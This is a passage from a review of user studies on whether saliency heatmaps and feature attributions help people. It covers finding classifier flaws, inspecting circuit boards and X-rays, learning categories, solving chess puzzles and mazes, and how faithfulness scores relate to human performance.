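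Crowd workers chose the better of two text classifiers more often when they saw messages selected this way than when they saw random ones. In another experiment, workers repaired the faulty religion classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten messages with LIME's highlights and marked words the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's marked words, gave each new version to five more workers, and then repeated the process once.

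The workers didn't need to know anything about machine learning, and each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, the classifiers did much better on web pages that the workers had never seen. The classifiers improved more with selected messages than with random ones.

The method favours patterns that affect many predictions, so it could easily overlook a tag on 2 per cent of X-rays. Ribeiro and colleagues had not worked out how to apply it to photographs, where it is hard to say which patches of different pictures count as the same feature.

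### Developers at work

Developers rarely rely on heatmaps alone. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) first interviewed practitioners about how they look for faults in image classifiers. Some said they formed a hypothesis from one picture and then checked it on others. Several wanted to know how often a pattern occurred, such as the share of woodpecker photographs in which the classifier had used the cactus the bird was standing on.

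The researchers built an interface for finding faults in a classifier of bird species and tested it with 18 practitioners. It offered heatmaps, written summaries of the features the classifier used, and ways to search and compare cases. Two-thirds of the practitioners found faults, usually by combining several kinds of explanation. Others misread the explanations and named the wrong faults, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. For example, someone who already suspects that the classifier relies on the background may treat a highlighted branch as proof without checking whether the classifier still recognises the bird when the branch is removed. Since everyone had the same interface, the study cannot show how much the heatmaps contributed.

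### Software that looks for the flaw

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from fault-finding experiments might not carry over to real development work, and called for a shared collection of deliberately flawed datasets and models. Some newer user studies do not test fault-finding. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They said whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings do not measure whether the students would have noticed a faulty network, and a map that led them to trust a faulty network would be harmful.

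Other recent work uses software to suggest what the flaw might be, so the user does not have to guess. Even highly accurate models can have such flaws. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two classifiers that both did well on a task involving glasses but relied on quite different irrelevant patterns.

*UNBOX* (2026) introduced a method for describing in words the cues an image classifier uses. The method generates pictures that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, then collects words for what they contain. It showed that one classifier relied more on background vegetation than on the flower to recognise daisies. A developer who reads "vegetation" can test whether the classifier depends on it, whereas a developer who sees a heatmap of one daisy would still have to work out what the highlighted area had in common with other pictures.

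For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) screens possible cues by looking at cases where the cue points to the wrong label. Suppose a classifier may have learned that film reviews mentioning an Oscar are positive. The software takes only the negative reviews and compares how often the classifier calls them positive with and without the word:

$$P(\hat{y}=\text{positive}\mid \text{Oscar},\ y=\text{negative}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\hat{y}=\text{positive}\mid \text{no Oscar},\ y=\text{negative})$$

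Here $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one. If the rates are 30 and 10 per cent, the word is probably misleading the classifier. The comparison needs to use only negative reviews because mentions of an Oscar may well be more common in positive ones, where the classifier could be right for other reasons. The software then uses altered texts to test the cues that pass this screening.

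*SpurLens* (2025) applies a related idea to language models that can process images. It ranks pictures by how clearly they show a possible cue and compares the model's performance at the two ends of the ranking. For 20 pairs of objects and cues, the performance differences it found had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on cues that people labelled by hand.

Developers using these methods still have to decide whether relying on a cue is a flaw. If a classifier recognises a space bar partly by the hands typing on it, that may not matter for sorting holiday photographs, but it would matter in a factory that inspects new keyboards.

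## Tasks in which highlighting improved decisions

Highlighting has clearly improved people's performance in a few tasks, among them inspecting circuit boards, solving chess puzzles and finding the way out of large mazes. In most of these tasks, the hard part was knowing where to look.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran two experiments in which one group saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image and another saw the same score with a heatmap. Participants knew that a score below 90 suggested an abnormality and that the AI could be wrong.

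In the first experiment, in 2021, 48 experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. The heatmap marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so its meaning was clearer than that of a Grad-CAM heatmap. In the second, in 2024, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions, which are often small and easy to miss, on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion.

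| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 percentage points for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer when using the heatmaps.

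The AI alone reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent on the circuit boards. Workers who saw only its score did worse, mainly because they missed more defects. Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI on average, and 73 per cent of them beat it. They were also better than the workers without heatmaps at accepting right predictions and overruling wrong ones. The evidence on wrong predictions is thin because, judging by its accuracy figures, the AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards. Heatmaps may have worked unusually well on those five.

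The benefit did not depend on factory experience. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with crowd workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, perhaps because anyone can recognise an empty space where a component should be.

The radiologists' gain came from clearing more healthy lungs. The published averages imply that they correctly cleared about 77 per cent of these with heatmaps and 68 per cent without. They were probably not just deferring to the AI, which on its own found only 71.4 per cent of the lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2 per cent. If they had followed it more often on every kind of X-ray, clearing that many more healthy lungs would have lowered the share of lesions they found by about 7 percentage points, but they found as many with heatmaps as without. Seeing that the highlighted spot is only a blood vessel may make a radiologist more confident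 that the lungs are healthy. In contrast, heatmaps led the ophthalmologists described earlier to overdiagnose healthy eyes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, also found both positive and negative effects of explainability.

Radiologists overruled somewhat fewer of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps than without, although this comparison again rests on about five images. Senoner and colleagues conclude that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but their results support this only for the factory task.

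### Heatmaps as teaching material

In teaching experiments, people see heatmaps only during practice and take the final test without help, so they cannot improve their scores just by following a good AI.

Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught crowd workers to distinguish five species of butterfly, three classes of retinal scan or three handwritten Chinese characters. Each learner practised on 20 images and then classified 20 new ones. After each practice answer, the software showed the correct label and, for some learners, alternated between the image and a heatmap made with a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The heatmap always explained the correct label.

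The table shows accuracy on the final test, with about 40 learners in each group.

| Subject | Random images, labels only | Random images, labels and heatmaps | Selected images, labels only | Selected images, labels and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Retinal scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

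The random images give the fairest comparison, because the two groups differed only in whether they saw heatmaps. Heatmaps raised accuracy by more than 11 points for retinal scans and Chinese characters. The two-point gain for butterflies could easily be due to chance.

For the other two groups, software selected images that should correct learners' likely mistakes. When it also showed heatmaps, it preferred typical images and heatmaps that were easy to read. It estimated the difficulty of a heatmap as

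$$\text{diff}(e) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e(j)\log e(j)$$

Here $e(j)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $j$, between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the number of pixels. Values of 0 and 1 add nothing to the sum, so a sharply bounded patch counts as easy and a diffuse one as difficult.

This selection failed for the Chinese characters. The fourth practice image was an odd-looking example of the character learners had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. They later did badly on one of the three characters. Mac Aodha and colleagues then had people judge which characters looked alike, rated by hand how readable the heatmaps were, and used both to select new images. Learners' accuracy rose to 65.4 per cent with heatmaps, compared with 53.1 per cent without heatmaps on similarly selected images. The poorly chosen examples had evidently outweighed the benefit of the heatmaps.

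Ordinary heatmaps are less suited to teaching people to tell very similar species apart, because the heatmaps for each species look much the same. In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) therefore combined the heatmaps for two species to find the regions that favour one over the other. For a cardinal and a summer tanager, this method highlights mainly the head. They found that these highlights improved students' performance in teaching experiments. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) reports a similar result for people learning to identify birds.

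Müller found that, among tasks about the image itself, heatmaps consistently helped only with learning categories, though few studies had tested this. The gains for similar leaves in Colin and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, since participants also learned from highlighted examples.

### Chess puzzles

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tested whether highlighting chess pieces helps people find a winning move. To determine which pieces mattered to a chess program's chosen move, their software removed one piece at a time and had the program re-evaluate the position.

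An older method, by Iyer and colleagues, scores a piece by how much its removal lowers the value of the chosen move. This can highlight a queen that has nothing to do with the move, because losing a queen makes almost every move worse. Puri and colleagues' method uses the score

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a), \qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

Here $s$ is the position, $s'$ is the same position without the piece, and $P$ measures how good the chosen move $\hat a$ is relative to all the others. $D$ measures how much removing the piece changes the relative values of the other moves. A piece therefore scores highly only if removing it makes the chosen move less attractive without much changing how the other moves compare. The irrelevant queen scores low because removing it affects all the moves about equally.

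Forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, the range of strong amateurs, tried to solve 15 puzzles. They saw each puzzle either without highlights or with one of three kinds of highlights.

| Highlights | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| New method | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

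The new highlights made players faster and more accurate, while both older kinds made them less accurate. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused players by highlighting several unrelated pieces. Their figures show that players did far worse with Iyer and colleagues' highlights than with none, although they describe those highlights as marginally better than none.

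The program had presumably solved the puzzles, so good highlights revealed part of the answer. The experiment shows that highlighting the right pieces helps players find a move, but not that it helps them judge whether a program's move is good.

### Mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested that kind of judgment with 731 crowd workers. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

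| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggested exit alone or with highlighted route, in small, medium and large mazes | Highlights reduced it in large mazes only |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Higher with written directions in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | Several displays in large mazes, including a route that turned blue after crossing a wall | Lowest with the blue route |
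| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents for each right answer, in large mazes | Lower with the larger bonus |

Highlights also improved accuracy in the large mazes. Written directions describing the same kind of route did not improve accuracy over showing the suggested exit alone. Nobody who saw the route highlighted in blue accepted a wrong answer, but that group had only 15 people. Studies 2 and 3 reused data from earlier groups.

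Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people accept an AI's answer when checking it would take more effort than the expected improvement is worth to them. Suppose a right answer earns 50 cents, and solving a large maze takes effort that a person would pay 20 cents to avoid. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, solving every maze instead of accepting its answers gains an average of 20 per cent of 50 cents, or 10 cents per maze. That is less than the effort is worth to the person, who therefore relies on the AI.

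If following a highlighted route takes only 2 cents of effort, checking the answer is worthwhile. The person must still solve the one maze in five where the route hits a wall, which adds an average of 4 cents, so checking costs 6 cents and gains 10. In a small maze that takes 2 cents of effort to solve, people will check the answer with or without a highlight. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, even checking a highlighted route isn't worthwhile.

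A fifth study, with 76 people, measured how much pay participants would give up for the AI's explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions, so they valued explanations more when those explanations saved them more effort.

These highlights showed a solution to the maze rather than the influence of each part of it, so they were not feature attributions. They also made every mistake visible as a route through a wall. The results may not carry over to attributions such as SHAP scores, which, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

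### Checking an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. They compare a maze to mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no connected points match. If people can recognise every right answer, even a poor AI is useful. Someone who solves 80 per cent of problems alone would reach 82 per cent with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time, because they would accept its right answers and solve 80 per cent of the rest themselves.

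A highlight may let people confirm an answer but not rule one out. A highlighted route that passes through a wall shows that the AI has made a mistake, but its exit could still be right, since another route might lead there. Whether people can verify an answer also depends on the question. If the task were to find the exit with the shortest route, a highlighted route to one exit would not be enough to check the answer, but the shortest routes to all the exits would be.

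Fok and Weld see two common obstacles with attributions. An AI can give a wrong answer for a plausible reason, as with the guitar photograph. It can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and the person may then wrongly reject it or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five tasks where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without explanations. However, Fok and Weld knew the studies' results when they made these judgments, and it is not always obvious whether an explanation allows verification. In Quizbowl, one of the five tasks, highlights can show an expert which clue fits a guess but may not prove the guess right.

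The argument fits the factory experiment well, because a worker can look at the marked component and see whether it is faulty. It fits the radiology results less well. If heatmaps had let radiologists verify the AI's answers, the radiologists should have rejected more of its mistakes, but they did not. Examining a highlighted spot can reveal that one suspected lesion is harmless, but not that the rest of the lung is healthy.

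In the chess experiment, the highlights helped players search for a move, which they could then verify by working out the replies. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases and accept that explanations may help people learn. Their argument does not apply to the teaching studies, because learners already knew that the labels were right.

They also argue that an explanation of a single decision need not be faithful. A highlighted route out of a maze is just as useful for checking the AI's choice of exit if the AI chose the exit another way and drew the route afterwards.

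### What the successful tasks have in common

These results suggest that highlighting helps when people have trouble finding the relevant part of the input but can judge it once they see it, and when the highlights usually mark it correctly.

The maze studies tested most directly how much ease of judgment matters, by showing people similar routes as highlights, as written directions or with the error marked in blue. The evidence from images is indirect. A missing component is obvious once a worker looks at the right spot, whereas highlighting wrinkles did not help people judge a face's age.

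The maze studies also varied how long people had to search, and highlights helped only in the largest mazes. None of the image experiments described here varied search time, so its importance there is inferred from differences between tasks. Radiologists looking for small lesions gained 4.7 points, while the hospital clinicians described earlier gained only 1.5 points from heatmaps with the standard model. The clinicians were diagnosing diseases that often affect large areas of the lungs, so locating the disease may not have been their main difficulty. Senoner and colleagues offer another explanation, that the clinicians may have trusted the AI less because they had also seen biased models. Dermatologists also gained little from outlined signs of melanoma, and they did not have to find the mole first.

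The chess experiment is the best evidence that highlights must mark the right place to improve decisions. In a separate test on 100 puzzles, the method that helped players also best identified the pieces that three stronger players considered important. But the methods also differed in how many pieces they highlighted, so accuracy may not fully explain the players' results. The student radiographers did worse with heatmaps from an AI that was often wrong, which is also consistent with the need for accurate highlights.

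## Whether more faithful attributions help people more

People seem to need a faithful attribution when it is their only guide to what a model is doing. When they can judge a picture for themselves, even a badly misleading heatmap has made little difference to their decisions. The evidence is still thin, since only 14 of the 68 studies in Müller's review compared people's performance with the scores that software calculates for heatmaps. Müller concludes that the two usually diverge.

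### Scoring faithfulness by computer

Nobody knows exactly which pixels drove a large network's output, so researchers estimate faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, software blacks out a photograph's pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's score for the predicted class after each step. If the heatmap highlights the pixels that matter, the class score should fall quickly. The deletion score is the average class score across all steps, so lower is better.

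Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog". One heatmap ranks the dog's muzzle first, then its ears, its body and the grass. Another ranks the same four patches in the opposite order.

| Patches blacked out | Class score, muzzle first | Class score, grass first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average (deletion score) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

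The first heatmap is more faithful by this test. An insertion test instead starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so a good heatmap makes the class score rise quickly.

In both tests, as with LIME's greyed-out copies, the class score may fall because the altered photograph looks strange, even if the missing pixels did not matter. Baer and colleagues note that the results also depend on how the software alters the pixels and on which class the network predicted.

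Other measures compare the heatmap with a region that ought to matter, usually a box drawn around the object. One is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the box. If the pixel scores add up to 50 and those inside the box add up to 30, the result is 60 per cent. The pointing game measures how often, over many pictures, the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box.

These scores assume that the network used the object. A faithful heatmap for the husky and wolf classifier would highlight the snow and score badly. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, warns that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful map can reveal an unintended shortcut.

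A heatmap can score well without any connection to the model. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre of every picture will often land inside the box around the subject. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some real methods also hardly depend on the model.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews and compared its heatmaps with maps that ignored the model. In a deletion test of 17 maps, 12 beat a random map on photographs that an AI had edited, and eight did so on photographs that an AI had generated entirely. A central blob and an outline of the picture's edges did not beat the random map on either kind of photograph. No map beat the random one for an earlier version of the detector, which classified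 almost every edited photograph as genuine. A method's faithfulness to one model may therefore not carry over to another.

### Heatmaps with known errors

Baer and colleagues avoided these difficulties by using synthetic data and a simulated AI, so they knew what a correct heatmap would show. Each picture was a curve of 200 points that wandered at random and contained one added peak or valley, 30 points wide. The simulated AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. The random wandering produced bumps of similar size, so people could not easily tell which one had been added without the heatmap. The heatmap marked the place, but people still had to see whether the curve went up or down there to know the answer.

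The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to four groups. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted the right part of the curve. The other three saw heatmaps with the highlighting shifted sideways, so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the added peak or valley. Otherwise the heatmaps looked alike. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, learning the right answer after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

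| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Right predictions | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

People's accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70 per cent correct than with either of the better kinds. It was almost the same with heatmaps that were 55 per cent correct, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more. They conclude that a heatmap may have to exceed some threshold of correctness, between 70 and 100 per cent, before people can learn much from it. But the levelling-off is not surprising, because people with 70 per cent correct heatmaps were already only 4.4 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which left little room for a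 further fall.

The result for the step from 100 to 85 per cent was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The experiment therefore neither established a loss nor ruled out one of more than 10 points (two extra errors in 20), the size the researchers had decided would matter. They think real attribution methods could plausibly differ by about as much as this step, so a developer who replaces one method with a slightly more faithful one cannot tell from these results whether users will benefit.

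#### Why perfect heatmaps were not enough

The average of 69.0 per cent for perfect heatmaps combines two groups. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. When heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Poorer heatmaps thus mainly reduced the number of people who mastered the task, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

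Baer and colleagues could not determine why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some may not have understood the display. If they looked only at the colours and ignored the curve, even a correctly marked peak would not have helped them. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted areas, not the shape of the curve, when asked about the AI's pattern.

Predicting the AI's answers well did not guarantee that people knew what it was doing. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two named no pattern. The 11 who did not name the peaks and valleys may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. Even so, a developer in the same position could predict a model's answers and give colleagues the wrong reason for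 them.

People's own ratings were also a poor guide to how accurately they predicted. In the group with the least correct heatmaps, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did little better than guessing. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed. Higher ratings of the explanations consistently went with more accurate predictions only in the perfect-heatmap group.

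The threshold may be different for other tasks. Shifting the heatmap could be especially harmful in this one, because a highlight shifted halfway off a peak covers only a slope, which may look the same as one side of a valley. Real attributions are more likely to have scattered errors, which might matter less. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help them.

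### Misleading heatmaps and guesses of age

Faces differ from these curves because people can estimate someone's age without a heatmap. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, the study of faces and wrinkles mentioned earlier, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess the ages of people in photographs. Most participants saw an image network's prediction, and some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap.

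The predictions always came from the same good network, so only the quality of the heatmap varied. The genuine heatmaps came from that network too, and mostly covered the eyes and lines on the face. The misleading ones came from a different network, trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age, and often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random heatmaps placed coloured blobs near the edge of the picture.

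| What participants saw besides the face | Average error in years | How reasonable the heatmaps seemed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and genuine heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and misleading heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions clearly helped, but adding a heatmap changed the average error by no more than 0.4 years. The average errors for the different heatmaps fell in the order one would expect if faithfulness mattered slightly, but none of the differences between them was statistically significant. Describing the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a cartoon picture, produced the same average error as the genuine heatmaps.

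Chu and colleagues also measured how close people's guesses were to the network's predictions. Misleading and random heatmaps did not move guesses significantly further from the predictions, even when the predictions were poor. But the margins of error were wide enough that random heatmaps could have moved guesses as much as 1.5 years further away, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of trust.

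Participants' comments show why the effect was small. Some noticed that the highlights made no sense, and one described them as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But many judged the predicted age on its own merits, since they could estimate age from the face without knowing which pixels led to the prediction. One person thought the AI had done badly at recognising faces, yet decided that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

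### Highlights that look sensible

Meaningless highlights can lower people's opinion of a model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review a simulated classifier's labels for 40 photographs of cats and dogs. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time for half the students and 70 per cent for the others. Some students saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, some on the background or indistinct patches of fur, and some saw no highlights.

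The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or highlights, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. By both measures, students who had seen meaningless highlights judged the classifier's accuracy to be lower than students who had seen no highlights did. Meaningful highlights did not raise students' estimates above those of the group without highlights.

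These students could easily tell a cat from a dog, so they had seen how often the classifier was right, but the highlights still changed their opinion of it. The task may have encouraged this, because the students had to rate how well the highlights explained the label after every photograph. Each combination of highlights and accuracy also had only about ten students.

The researchers drew all the highlights by hand, without a real model, so the experiment tested whether highlights made sense to people, not whether they were faithful. Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier may have used a patch of grass. An accurate heatmap would then look meaningless and lower people's trust, perhaps with good reason, while an unfaithful heatmap covering the dog's face would not.

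Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, studied sensible-looking heatmaps from real networks. People judged from body shape whether someone was obese and, in a task they found harder, from a face whether someone was drowsy. For each task, the researchers trained one network on pictures with the background removed and another on pictures that included it. They used Grad-CAM to make heatmaps for both networks, but people found the heatmaps from the network trained without backgrounds easier to interpret.

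In the main experiment, 209 people each judged 50 pictures, with or without heatmaps. When they had to accept or reject the AI's answers about drowsiness, showing heatmaps reduced their trust overall, but easily interpreted heatmaps increased it. The same researchers later ran an experiment with a visual search task, reported in *Experimental investigation of XAI design for visual task* (2024), and again found that easily interpreted heatmaps raised trust when the task was complex.

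In the drowsiness task, however, people who considered the AI more reliable and competent tended to accept its answers less often. Maehigashi and colleagues had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers, and suggest that those who trusted it may therefore have tried to teach it.

Müller lists another of the team's experiments, *Experimental investigation of human acceptance of AI suggestions* (2023), among the studies in which heatmaps made people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. In an accept-or-reject task, this means people also accept more wrong answers. A heatmap that looks sensible can therefore increase overreliance, whether or not it is faithful.

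### Ratings, human tasks and computed scores

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether faithfulness scores, people's ratings and people's performance favour the same methods. If they did, researchers could use whichever of the three measures was easiest to use. The participants were 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a kind of gradient map that mainly traces the edges of objects.

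The participants considered 12 classes that a ResNet-50 network could recognise. For each class, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that class the network would label correctly. They then predicted whether it would be right about each of six other photographs. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers separately calculated seven scores for the heatmaps, three of which appear here.

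| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
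| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

The ratings did not differ significantly. Participants estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM and made significantly fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME. Guided backpropagation had the best results on four of the seven computed scores. Deletion and insertion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, but guided backpropagation did best on deletion and Grad-CAM did best on insertion.

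Kares and colleagues also examined whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose heatmaps scored well. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. All these correlations come from the same 12 classes, so a few classes with unusual accuracy could have produced some of them.

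With Grad-CAM, the average error in estimated accuracy was only two or three percentage points lower than with the other methods. No group worked without heatmaps, so even the best method may not have helped. The methods' heatmaps also look different, which makes the cause of Grad-CAM's advantage hard to identify. People may simply find a few coloured blobs easier to use than traced edges.

### When faithfulness matters

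Other comparisons of attribution methods have found similarly weak links between computed scores and how much the methods help people. Nguyen and colleagues found that the scores poorly predicted how accurately people judged labels with each method's help, and Colin and colleagues found no clear link between scores and how well people predicted a classifier's answers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight Shapley variants that differed on computed measures such as stability, but none significantly improved decisions. Baer and colleagues observe that the methods in such studies often have similar scores and also differ in appearance and complexity, so a real effect of faithfulness could easily go unnoticed.

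Effects are easier to find when researchers deliberately make some explanations wrong. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people classified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly if they were not experts. Novices have to trust explanations that an expert can see do not fit the bird. Baer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations harmed their performance even after they stopped using the AI.

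Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied software that recognises activities in videos. People performed worse and agreed with the system less when given inaccurate explanations than when given none. Participants may have depended on the explanations to save time, because checking a video takes much longer than looking at a photograph. This could explain why the result differs from the one for faces, even though people can also understand videos without help.

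These results fit the idea that faithfulness matters most when people cannot easily judge the answer themselves. Baer and colleagues' participants could learn almost nothing from the curves alone, and their accuracy fell close to chance when the heatmaps were in the wrong place. Chu and colleagues' participants could see the face and the predicted age, so they could ignore the heatmap. However, the tasks also differed, since Baer and colleagues asked what the AI would answer, while Chu and colleagues asked for the true age. No experiment described here has used the same faithful and unfaithful heatmaps with both familiar and unfamiliar material, so the explanation remains an inference from separate studies.

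It also implies that developers need faithful attributions more than most decision makers do. A developer may know that a photograph shows a husky, but cannot tell from the photograph whether the classifier used the animal or the snow. If the classifier used the snow but an unfaithful heatmap highlights the husky's face, the developer will miss the flaw.

Faithfulness and helpfulness could conflict when a model is wrong. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the AI always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that accurately showed what the AI relied on also showed which part of the curve mattered. They propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately in future experiments. If an AI relied on an irrelevant bump, a faithful heatmap would highlight that bump, while an unfaithful one might highlight the true peak. The unfaithful heatmap could then help people classify the curve while misleading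 them about the AI.
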